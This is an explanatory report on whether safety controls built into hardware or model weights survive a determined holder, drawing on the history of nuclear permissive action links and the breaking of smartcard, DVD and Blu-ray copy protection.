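# Can safety controls embedded in hardware or model weights survive a determined holder?

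## What it means for a control to survive its holder

An embedded control is a restriction that a maker builds into a device or model so that the restriction keeps working after the product leaves the maker's hands. Examples include the code lock inside a nuclear weapon, the copy protection in a disc player, and the mechanism that keeps unapproved apps off an iPhone. Researchers have proposed similar controls for the chips that train and run AI models, such as a licence check that halts the chip if nobody renews the licence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) calls these hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning features of AI hardware that serve a security or governance purpose. AI companies also train their models to refuse certain requests. That restriction is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can run. In each case, someone other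 than the maker holds the device or model and may want to remove the restriction.

No public account describes anyone defeating the coded lock of a nuclear weapon, but locks on consumer goods have mostly failed. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) reported that attackers routinely broke smartcards. It also reported that a processor was vulnerable even though a government signals agency had called it the most secure generally available.

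Some civilian locks are strong, though. In the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson (2020) judged that the best security modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. One of these was the IBM 4758, a sealed processor that banks used to protect customers' PINs. Anderson and his students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way into the hardware, although they did find sequences of permitted commands that made it leak PINs and keys. Nuclear locks are also backed by armed guards, unannounced inspections and a rule that nobody may approach a weapon alone, as Anderson describes in *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of the same book. So the quality of the lock cannot fully explain the contrast.

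### Holder, issuer and insider

On an ordinary desktop computer, one party usually controls the machine, the software and the data. In *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, Schneier and Shostack (1999) pointed out that a smart card, a plastic card with a small computer inside, splits that control among five or six parties who may be hostile to one another. In this report, the holder is whoever physically has the device or a copy of the weights, and the issuer is whoever sets the restriction and keeps the means of lifting it. With a pay-TV card, the subscriber is the holder and the broadcaster is the issuer.

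The insider has authorised access to the device, its codes or its keys, and misuses or neglects them. For example, banks split the master key of a PIN module between two managers so that neither could load it alone. Anderson found that managers often gave both halves to the maintenance engineer for convenience, and in one case a dishonest engineer had them type the halves into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Steel or epoxy around the module would not have prevented this. Schneier and Shostack remark that insiders commit most attacks, so attacks with lasers and microscopes are only part of the threat.

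Possession gives the holder an advantage. A card thief has only until the owner notices the loss, and usually lacks the PIN. The legitimate holder has no such deadline and can work on the card at home or in a laboratory. Schneier and Shostack note that he may run any experiment he likes and destroy cards to learn how they work.

A holder with unlimited attempts can guess a short code quickly. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and a machine that tries one a second gets through all of them in under three hours. At the same rate, a six-digit code takes less than twelve days and a twelve-digit code more than 30,000 years. A designer who has to keep the code short can make the device disable itself after, say, ten wrong codes. The chance of guessing a six-digit code is then 1 in 100,000.

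Spare copies weaken that protection. A holder with fifty units that share one code has 500 guesses, which raises the chance of finding the code to 1 in 2,000. More often, holders take the spares apart to extract their secrets, as pay-TV pirates have done with subscriber cards bought several dozen at a time. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, designers of nuclear weapons likewise assume that a renegade government that had stolen a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some of them, and some of its technicians, to get one working.

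### Picking, bypassing and preventing accidents

An attacker can try to pick or bypass any embedded control, just as someone without the key to an old car can pick the ignition lock or join the wires behind it. Picking means getting the lock to open as designed, using a code the attacker has guessed, stolen or read from the device's memory. Bypassing means making the device work without opening the lock, by cutting a circuit or replacing the software that does the checking.

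A longer code is harder to guess, but someone who can reach the wires behind the keypad can bypass even a twelve-digit code. The designers of nuclear locks recognised from the start that bypass was the harder problem, and much of the engineering on AI chips will have to deal with it too.

Discussions of "safe" hardware also tend to blur the difference between safety devices, which prevent accidents, and security devices, which resist adversaries. The bar on a lawnmower that stops the blade when the user lets go is a safety device, and an owner who finds it annoying can tape it down. Few people would call that a design failure, because the bar is meant to protect users who want protection.

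Nuclear weapons have both kinds. Anderson describes an American practice that makes detonation depend on "authorization, environment, intent". The president or a lawful successor must have authorised the weapon's use. Sensors must have registered the right conditions, such as weightlessness for a missile warhead or an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity for an artillery shell. The officer in charge must have sent an unambiguous command. The code lock that enforces authorisation is a security device. The other two requirements mainly guard against accidents, although an environmental sensor also hinders a thief who has taken a warhead without its missile.

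The difference shows up in the arithmetic. American designers wanted the chance of a weapon arming itself in a fire or a crash to be below one in a million, and got there with two independent switches, each with a chance of less than one in a thousand of closing by accident:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Multiplying the two switches' failure probabilities is valid as long as the causes are accidental, such as a fire. But a person who knows the signals that close both switches and can reach the inputs will send them, so the probability that both close is then close to one. The US government has usually left the special arming signal in these safety systems unclassified, which suggests that nobody counted on it to stop an enemy. A failure rate that engineers measured under accidental conditions is therefore no evidence of how well the control would resist a hostile holder.

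### What the locks are made of

*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey from IBM's research laboratory, sorts physical protection into three kinds. Tamper-resistant devices are hard to open, but a careful attacker may leave no trace, so the owner may never learn of the loss. Tamper-responding devices detect an intrusion, like a burglar alarm, but when no guard is nearby the device itself has to respond, usually by erasing its secrets. Tamper-evident devices only show afterwards that someone opened them, so they are useless unless someone inspects them. One example Weingart gives is a white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

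Each kind has a drawback. Steel is heavy, and a device that erases itself will sometimes do so when no one is attacking it. Such a device has to treat cold as a sign of attack, but aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and Anderson recalls buying security modules on eBay that arrived dead. If the issuer makes the alarm less sensitive, the device becomes easier to attack.

The casing often protects a secret key, a number that opens the lock for anyone who knows it. A building access card typically contains one. The door's reader checks that the card has the right key, and an employee who extracted it could make as many extra cards as he liked, so the key must stay hidden even from the person carrying the card.

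A digital signature avoids part of this difficulty by using a pair of keys. The issuer signs a message with a private key that never leaves the issuer's premises, and a device checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so it need not be secret. A phone checks its maker's software updates this way. Someone who takes the phone apart finds only the public key, which cannot be used to forge an update.

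The arrangement is less secure when the device itself has to do the signing. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes earthquake sensors designed to sit in another country's test site and report on nuclear explosions. Each side expected the other to cheat, so the sensor had to generate its private key after both sides had sealed the package. The key is therefore in the holder's territory, and its secrecy depends on the steel tube and concrete around the sensor.

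Even if the private key is kept off the device, a holder may try to swap the public key or remove the check. Some component in the device has to verify the rest, and nothing verifies that component. It is called the root of trust, which NIST, the American standards institute, defines in its glossary as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In a phone or laptop it is typically a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the next program to load, which checks the operating system, and so on. If the holder finds a flaw in the first program, none of the later checks can be relied on.

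Attestation extends the idea to someone at a distance. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document for internet engineers, describes the steps. A trusted part of the machine measures the software that is running and signs the result. A verifier compares this evidence with the expected values, and a third party then decides what to do. A bank's computer, for example, might refuse to transact with a machine that fails the comparison. According to CNAS, Google uses a similar method to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The weak point is again the signing key, because a holder who extracts it can sign a false report about what the machine is doing.

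### Four measures of survival

Nearly any control will hold against somebody for a while, so asking whether it "survives" is too blunt. It is more useful to ask how long the control holds, what a break costs, how many units one break opens, and whether anyone notices the break.

A control's survival time starts when a capable holder begins trying to defeat it, which may be long after the device ships. If nobody has attacked a lock in thirty years, its record is little evidence that it would withstand an attack. How long a control must survive depends on its use. A pay-TV card has to last until the broadcaster replaces it, and a stolen bomb has to stay locked until its owner recovers or destroys it.

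Breaking a control takes skill, equipment and money, and can ruin some units in the process. In 1991, IBM engineers divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders with specialised training, and funded organisations that can assemble whole teams. Anderson considers the scheme a bit dated, because outsiders now rent equipment that only the funded organisations once had. A device can therefore become easier to break even if the device itself stays the same.

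The number of units matters because finding a break and repeating it are different expenses. If the first break costs *F* and each repetition costs *m*, then opening *n* units costs

*F* + *n* × *m*

Suppose, hypothetically, that working out how to unlock an AI chip costs $1 million, and that the laboratory work to unlock each chip costs another $5,000 (*m*). Unlocking 10,000 chips then costs $51 million, or $5,100 per chip. If the unlocking method is instead a program that anyone can copy, *m* is close to zero and the cost falls to about $100 per chip.

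The second case is a class break, which Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, explains with doors. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. A flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let one attacker make a card that opens every room, and once he publishes his software, people with no skill can do the same. Anderson reports that reverse engineering a single contactless card, the Mifare, compromised many building locks and transport ticketing systems.

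How much a class break matters depends on how many units the holder needs. A thief with one bomb needs only one success, so *F* is nearly the only obstacle. Someone who wants to train a large AI model needs thousands of chips, so *m* may determine whether they succeed. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that state laboratories could open and alter individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat, because it would spread through an entire production run.

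Detection also matters, because an issuer who learns of a break can change the codes, replace the cards or send inspectors, while one who doesn't will keep relying on a control that no longer works. Weingart therefore asks that physical security give an attack a low probability of success and a high probability of being detected, either during the attack or later. Later detection is good enough for a bank, but it is not much use if the first misuse of the device is catastrophic.

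### Four positions

Some people think a built-in lock can last. They can cite the assurance target Anderson quotes for American weapons, which is the belief that a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory would still fail without the code. Others expect a holder with enough time to defeat the lock eventually, and Anderson and Kuhn's conclusion that trusting tamper resistance is problematic supports this view.

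Ansari asks that circumvention cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and that a state attacking its own chips leave evidence for inspectors to find. This is a lower standard than requiring controls that cannot be circumvented. Some people think nobody should build such controls into AI chips at all, because the monitoring intrudes on privacy, the power to disable chips remotely gives a few chip-producing countries leverage over everyone else, and governments may abuse both. These objections would still apply if the controls were impossible to circumvent, and might be stronger.

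## The case that a built-in lock can hold: how nuclear weapons were locked

The case that a built-in lock can last starts with American nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe, but keeping an army there large enough to stop one was politically infeasible. It stationed nuclear weapons in Europe instead, many of them for allied aircraft and missiles to deliver. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody until the president released them, but the aircraft and pilots belonged to the allies.

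In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the storage sites with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts how Agnew came upon German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American soldier guarding them what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. In another version, reprinted in *Nuclear Command and Control*, the sentry was 18, had a carbine and said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. In both versions, American control over the weapons depended on one soldier.

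At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, described American custody as a token. "The fiction of possession exists", he said, but in some cases the allies effectively had the weapon. He recalled that Agnew had suggested an electronic device, with a master control in American hands, to guard against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt".

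Agnew's memorandum of January 1961 described a prototype in two parts joined by a cable. Soldiers would enter a code at a connector they could reach from outside. A small decoder deep inside the weapon would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the code. The decoder's position was its main protection, because bypassing it would require taking the bomb apart and putting it back together.

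### What Kennedy ordered

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which committed the government to buying "permissive links" for every nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands. A permissive link, later called a permissive action link (PAL), is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone arming it without the right code. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to that crisis.

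Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had costed five programmes. The narrowest, covering the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood on alert, would have cost $2.9 million and finished in June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered American forces, weapons based in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters. It was expected to cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) followed in March.

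Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve. It might stop a single psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirement of American control, or prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in combat. It might also make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Historians of the programme disagree about which of these worries mattered most. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Anderson points out that a deranged American officer came first on Wiesner's list. But Wiesner ranked the problems from technically easiest to hardest, so the ranking is poor evidence of his priorities. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 message to a cryptography mailing list, attributes the order to install the locks to concern about the host countries and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning the bases. Holifield's testimony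 supports at least the concern about the host countries.

Only the last of Wiesner's purposes concerns a determined holder, and he told Kennedy that the locks available in 1962 could not fully achieve it. Further development was needed to make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the existing equipment to give "probably decisive protection against individual psychotics" and to deter misuse by troops. Some bombs would get only a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, as a stopgap. He had no hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be deployed close to the front line.

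Wiesner also noted that headquarters could, if necessary, give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon. Control would then be the same as it was before the lock, so the protection depended from the start on who had the code.

### From combination locks to Category F

Over the next quarter-century, the weapons laboratories produced several generations of locks. Older locks stayed in service alongside newer ones, and about half of the locks in Europe were still mechanical in 1981. Published accounts describe the following types.

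| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Physically blocks access to parts needed for arming; some versions let two people hold half the code each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; works from the cockpit; crews can check the code, relock the weapon and change the code; later versions limit wrong tries |
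| Category C | 6 digits | Limits wrong tries; possibly just a later version of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits, several valid codes | Separate codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with microelectronics |

Part of this account comes from a declassified Department of State list, *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975). The catalogue date is probably too early, because the text mentions the Department of Energy, which was created in 1977. The list describes PALs as "supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons, so even the officials who ran the programme did not present them as the only protection.

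The ability to change a code, or rekey, matters whenever a code has been disclosed. If headquarters releases codes during a crisis that then passes, the crews still know how to unlock their weapons. Rekeying in the field restores control without shipping every weapon home.

Any of six different six-digit codes would open a Category D lock, so headquarters could give a group of weapons a shared code and unlock them all with one message. *Nuclear Command and Control* links this to a change in American strategy in the 1960s and 1970s, from massive retaliation to a measured response. Under the new strategy, a president might want to release all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else.

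Extra valid codes make guessing easier, though. If a lock has *k* valid codes of *d* digits and allows *t* tries, the chance of a lucky guess is about

*k* × *t* / 10ᵈ

The number of tries that American locks allow is not public. If we again assume ten, having six valid six-digit codes instead of one raises the chance of guessing a valid code from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17,000. With six valid twelve-digit codes, the chance is about 1 in 17 billion. Anderson says the codes grew longer as the arming options multiplied. They stopped at twelve digits, and he also reports that the weapons laboratories found longer passwords unusable under battlefield conditions.

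Maintenance posed a different problem, because a technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code. The weapons therefore could not all share one code, but the president still needed a way to release thousands of them quickly. Anderson calls the requirement "one-wayness", meaning that headquarters must be able to work out each weapon's code from a master code, but a technician must not be able to work out the master code from a weapon.

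Headquarters can give each bomb its own code by feeding the master code and the bomb's serial number into a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform and impractical to reverse. Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography for this purpose, with the kind of paired keys that also produce digital signatures. But Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, found no sign of it in the locks themselves and thought their codes were too short for any known public-key method. He did learn of a prototype from the late 1980s that nobody deployed. Anderson and Bellovin could both be right if the cryptography is in the system that distributes the codes.

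Some codes have purposes other than unlocking the weapon. A training code produces a realistic response during an exercise but leaves the weapon locked. Other codes disable the weapon, which gives a crew about to be overrun a better option than shooting at it.

### From an unpickable lock to a weapon that ruins itself

Designers attached the first PALs to a weapon's circuitry but soon realised that a capable person could bypass them, so they moved the lock deep inside the weapon. Some locks carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Bellovin judged that bypassing these early locks was possible, though difficult.

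In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory began trying to build a weapon that would become useless if anyone interfered with its lock, having given up on making the lock indestructible. By 1964 they had shown that this would work, and the method went into weapons with Category D and F locks. If someone enters too many false codes or tries to bypass the lock, the weapon disables itself, and only the weapons plant can rebuild it. Some designs also enclose the lock, or the entire weapon, in a protective skin that disables the weapon when something penetrates it.

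A self-disabling weapon has to recognise an attack and finish damaging itself before the attacker can stop it, which may take a fraction of a second. A safe, by contrast, has to resist every tool for as long as the thief keeps working on it. Even with unlimited time, the holder of such a weapon can't experiment freely as the holder of a smart card can, because he loses the weapon if an experiment fails.

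Detecting the attack and destroying the right parts are still hard. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of airborne command posts, whose control devices blow themselves up to protect their codes. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key as two separate components more than a millimetre apart on the chip. The command case that travels with the president is thick partly to give its alarm circuit time to erase the code memory.

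*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, describes two types of system for ruining a weapon. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages them. A command disablement system works only when a person activates it. Neither system is fitted to every weapon, so engineers' beliefs about the best-protected designs may not hold for the rest of the arsenal.

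### How much weight the designers' claim can bear

Much of the public case for these locks rests on one sentence about the self-disabling designs. In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Stein and Feaver wrote that a thief who had a weapon, its drawings and a national laboratory's technical ability "would be unable to successfully cause a detonation without knowing the code". They introduced the claim with "It is currently believed" and did not name who believed it.

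If the claim is true, the lock withstands a very strong holder. Stein and Feaver assume the thief has the drawings, so the protection cannot depend on keeping the design secret. Consistent with that, the United States offered PAL technology to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined and said they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". American officials would hardly have approved the offer if they thought the design alone would let an enemy open American bombs, although the offer may have covered only part of the technology.

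The claim also rests on more than the designers' own opinion. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that competing agencies test the weapons' protections by attacking them as a hostile party would, which is better than a test by the people who built the lock. The results are secret, however, and Anderson himself treats Stein and Feaver's sentence as a target for the designers to meet.

Officials have made stronger and weaker claims for PALs. *Always/Never*, a release from Sandia, the laboratory that developed PALs, calls them an engineered barrier that prevents an unauthorised person with access to a weapon from using it. Admiral Gerald Miller told a congressional subcommittee in 1976 only that PALs reduce the probability of an unauthorised detonation. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that coded devices such as PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised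 acts, possibly because the manual had to cover older locks as well as Category F. Still, nine years after Stein and Feaver wrote, the department was not publicly claiming that PALs would stop a thief.

Nobody outside government can test whether these locks hold. Anderson's students could work on an IBM 4758 for five years and publish what they found, but no university can obtain a Category F lock. Even the basic principle of the lock is partly conjecture. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, considered several designs, including switches that cut off the power needed for detonation and encryption of the weapon's control software. He found hints of the switches in several sources but no evidence for the encrypted software, and concluded that he knew nothing definite about how PALs work. He also wrote that it "does not appear to be possible" to bypass the newest type. His view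 is an informed outsider's reading of public documents, so it adds little independent support to Stein and Feaver.

Capable people designed the later locks to defeat an expert thief, tested them against hostile teams and believed they had succeeded. This is a good reason to think the locks are strong, but a weaker reason to think that a laboratory with several weapons and several years could never open one.

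### The code that unlocks and the order to fire

A PAL code unlocks a weapon but does not give anyone permission to use it. Permission comes in a separate authorisation message, which the president or a lawful successor sends down the chain of command. The card the president carries holds codes that prove his identity, not PAL codes, so someone who found it could not unlock a weapon with it. Bellovin mentions that President Carter's card once went to the cleaners and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot.

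Air bases keep PAL codes in encrypted form, because an order to use the weapons may have to take effect within minutes. Access to the separate authorisation codes is much more restricted. Bellovin speculates that an authorisation message might also contain the key that decrypts the PAL codes.

The B-1 bomber is an example of this separation. Ground crews unlocked the PALs in its weapons before it took off on alert, but a second coded switch in the aircraft prevented the aircrew from using them until an authorisation code arrived. In NATO, according to the 1996 Department of Defense manual, the allied unit and the American custodians received orders through separate channels. The custodians handed over a weapon only after a valid order had come through both.

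A crew also has to know that an order is genuine. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example. A commander and a subordinate secretly agree that every real order will be a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337, so 349 and 686 are valid. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid order. But if he intercepts a real order, he can add or subtract 337 to make another, which is one reason to use such a secret only once.

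Strict separation could leave the weapons useless if an attack killed the president and every successor. One remedy, which Anderson also describes, is to divide a code among several officials so that no one of them can use it alone. Suppose the code is 4,271. Headquarters chooses a secret slope, say 35, and draws the line

*y* = 4,271 + 35*x*

One official receives the point where *x* = 1, which is 4,306, and another receives the point where *x* = 2, which is 4,341. Together they can work out that the line rises by 35 at each step and trace it back to the code, 4,271, at *x* = 0. Either official alone has only one point, and a line through it could have any value at *x* = 0. Adding more officials does not weaken the scheme, since any two of them can recover the code. Real systems use a more careful form of the same arithmetic.

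An authorisation lock can also be on the launcher instead of the weapon. In the mailing-list post *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin distinguishes a PAL, which sits behind the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, from a use-control system, which regulates the missile or other vehicle that carries the weapon. By his account, the all-zero code on American Minuteman missiles belonged to the launch system. A lock on the launcher does not protect a warhead that somebody has removed from it.

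### Why a sensor could not do the same job

Environmental sensors already hindered a thief who had a warhead without its missile, and the Department of Defense handbook credits trajectory sensing with control as well as safety. But a sensor measures only what is happening to the weapon, not who ordered the flight. The German pilots who worried Agnew had the right bombs on the right aircraft. If one of them had taken off without orders and released his bomb normally, no sensor designed for that bomb would have stopped him, and the only built-in device that could have was a coded lock.

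Soldiers carried atomic demolition charges to the target and set a timer, so there was no flight for a sensor to detect. The charges were also too small and simple for designers to place a permissive action link (PAL) out of reach inside. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the military therefore stored them in special containers that sensed tampering.

### Why the Navy did without

Kennedy's order covered bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, and Congress objected almost at once. At the hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Holifield said that locks on American ships might obstruct or delay an operation and were unnecessary where the weapons were completely under American control. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed and warned that a device introduced too hastily could in effect disarm American forces if a nuclear explosion destroyed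 the headquarters that held the codes.

Navy weapons at sea ended up without PALs because capture was unlikely, no foreign troops had custody, and submarines were hard to reach by radio. Extremely low-frequency signals reach a submerged submarine, but Bellovin puts their rate at one bit a minute. A random twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending one would take about 40 minutes. Certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, used PALs only when they were ashore.

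US submarines at first relied on procedure instead of a lock. A launch needed several keys, and most of the crew had to take part. By 1997 the Navy had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles, and crews now need an outside authorisation code to launch. British submarines instead carry the arming material in safes under the officers' control, with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. The British government feared that a lock with an external code would leave a submarine unable to retaliate if the people who held the code were dead.

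### Advantages that no consumer product has

Nuclear locks owe a good part of their strength to the institution around them. For most of a weapon's life, the people who physically hold it are the issuer's own troops, whom the military has screened and can punish, and a thief has to get past them first. The Department of Defense handbook requires forces that fail to prevent access to do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately. A lock that only delays a thief for the hours or days until they do may therefore be good enough. A company that sells a games console has no comparable right to recover it from the buyer by force.

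There are also few weapons to protect. The American stockpile in Europe numbered in the thousands, and each weapon had a known location and a responsible officer. An attacker cannot buy several dozen to practise on, as pay-TV pirates did with subscriber cards.

Nuclear weapons go back to the plant for maintenance or rebuilding, where technicians can replace an old lock or restore a weapon that has disabled itself by mistake. The makers of self-disabling AI chips would have to handle both problems with the hardware in a customer's building, possibly in another country.

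Above all, the issuer would rather have a ruined weapon than a stolen one that works. The owner of a disc player wants it to keep working, and a manufacturer whose players destroyed themselves after a few false alarms would soon go out of business. Even the American armed forces disliked the risk of finding their weapons locked when they needed them. According to Bellovin, the generals accepted PALs because the locks let them move nuclear weapons close to the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Copy protection offers no such benefit to the person who buys the player.

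## The case that the holder wins in the end: how copy protection was broken

The buyer of a disc player takes home everything he needs to defeat its copy protection. A studio sells him an encrypted film to watch but not copy. The player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the key and the decrypted film are both in a machine he owns. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, concluded that copy protection in software cannot work, however good the encryption is. Programmers can disguise the part of the player that handles the key, but Schneier thought this would delay attackers by only a couple of weeks.

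Schneier accepted that the scheme would work if a single piece of tamperproof hardware both decrypted and displayed the film, because an attacker could not run his tools inside it. But he considered tamperproof hardware "largely a myth". Much of the public evidence for that view came from Anderson and Kuhn's work three years earlier on smartcards and security chips.

### The warning about tamper-resistant chips

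Anderson and Kuhn write in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks kept their PIN modules in computer rooms and watched the service engineers, so fairly simple protection was enough. Pay-TV companies, by contrast, put their cards in the homes of the people most likely to attack them.

Exposing the chip in a smartcard took school chemistry and $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. Several hundred semiconductor laboratories worldwide could do much more. One team in Cambridge worked out the design of an Intel 80386, then a widely used processor, in two weeks.

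Kuhn used a cheaper attack to break the Dallas DS5002FP, which a signals agency had called the most secure processor on general sale. He exploited a weakness in how the chip handled encrypted instructions to extract its secrets without opening it. The work took him less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary PC and about $300 of other equipment.

A senior agency official who read a draft of the paper agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". This is an anonymous opinion from 1996, and the failure of Anderson's students to break into the IBM 4758 is some evidence against it. But the official was talking about opponents with far greater resources than a few students have.

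Anderson and Kuhn advised designing systems so that attackers could open a moderate number of devices without causing a disaster. A bank can follow this advice by checking transactions centrally and blocking stolen cards, but a film studio can't, because one opened player is enough to leak the film.

### Why one copy is enough

In 2002, Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers turned this problem into a general argument in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files without permission, from internet services to discs passed between friends. The paper begins with three assumptions.

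The first is that some fraction of the people who receive a widely distributed film, song or program will have it in a form they can copy. Some of them are experts who defeat the protection, and sometimes a copy leaks before anyone has protected it. The paper assumes this without proving it, but large numbers make it plausible. If *N* people own a player and each has an independent chance *p* of extracting a film and sharing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

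1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of a leak is more than 99 percent with five million owners and 0.005 percent with fifty.

The second assumption is that people will copy things if they can and find them interesting. Motives vary widely between products. Anderson observes that a phone's owner has no real motive to break into its SIM card, but that pay-TV is a more serious case. Biddle and colleagues themselves thought that in 2002 only determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars.

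The third assumption is that fast connections link these people. Together, the three assumptions imply that one leaked copy will eventually reach everyone who wants it. Even sophisticated protection is useless if copies spread instantly, but when people share only within small, isolated groups, a leak in one group does not reach the others, so even weak protection can be highly effective.

Once someone has released a decrypted film, nobody else has to break the copy protection. Freedom to Tinker (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". Even if every player needed its own laborious attack, one success would be enough. This makes copy protection weaker than if it were only vulnerable to class breaks, where every owner still has to apply the method to his own device.

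Biddle and colleagues were pessimistic about technical locks, but they did not claim that nothing could stop copying. They considered lawsuits the most powerful weapon against it, and pointed out that the courts had effectively closed Napster, a music-sharing service, by targeting its central index.

### The DVD: a weak lock and a careless licensee

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case brought by eight film studios, a New York federal court described how DVD copy protection was broken. The studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 and began selling discs early in 1997. About two and a half years later, in late September 1999, a 15-year-old Norwegian named Jon Johansen and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms reverse engineered a licensed player. They found its keys and the secret algorithm, and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs on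 ordinary computers.

Each DVD had its own key and carried about 400 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key in the system. Any licensed player could therefore open any disc, and so could anyone who extracted a single player key. The licences required manufacturers to hide their player keys, but according to Tech Insider's *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*, one of them, Xing, left its key unencrypted.

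The attackers got in through Xing's mistake, but CSS would have failed without it. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, showed that a home computer could work out a disc's key in less than 18 seconds without any player key. The designers had limited keys to 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities, to comply with American export rules. Because the cipher was poor, an attacker needed only about 34 million steps, some 33,000 times fewer than trying every key. Neither perfect hardware in every player nor leaving Xing's key off new discs would have stopped this attack.

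The studios responded by sending letters to website operators and then filing the lawsuit. The court barred the defendants, who published a hacker magazine, from posting DeCSS or linking to it. By then, hundreds of other sites were offering it. Schneier had predicted this in 1999, when he wrote that prosecuting the authors would not affect the tools they had already released.

CSS was badly designed, so its failure is poor evidence that a well-designed lock must fail. It also shows that a broken lock need not ruin the business that depends on it. By the time of the decision, more than five million American households owned DVD players, and the studios were issuing over 40 new titles a month. A studio can tolerate a lot of copying if enough people still pay, but an issuer who has to prevent every misuse cannot tolerate even one.

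### Blu-ray and HD DVD: a lock designed to recover

From 2006, a system called AACS protected the next generation of discs, Blu-ray and HD DVD. Its designers expected attackers to extract keys from players, so they allowed the issuer to revoke a leaked key by making new discs that the key could not decrypt.

Attackers began cracking individual discs around December 2006. Schneier (2007) reported in *More AACS Cracking* that one of them published a key in February 2007 that gave access to every disc then available. Software players were again the weak point. *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* describes how hackers found a key by probing WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a PC. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007), the licensing authority had found no problems with stand-alone players and said it could respond to future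 attacks by replacing keys again.

The authority, AACS LA, could not revoke the keys at once. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, explains that this would have stopped the affected programs from playing discs for law-abiding customers as well. The authority's contracts also entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice. In April the authority told customers to install an online update, and the studios then issued discs that rejected the old keys.

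The first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after a player's key first appeared online. On 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority revoked all the others.

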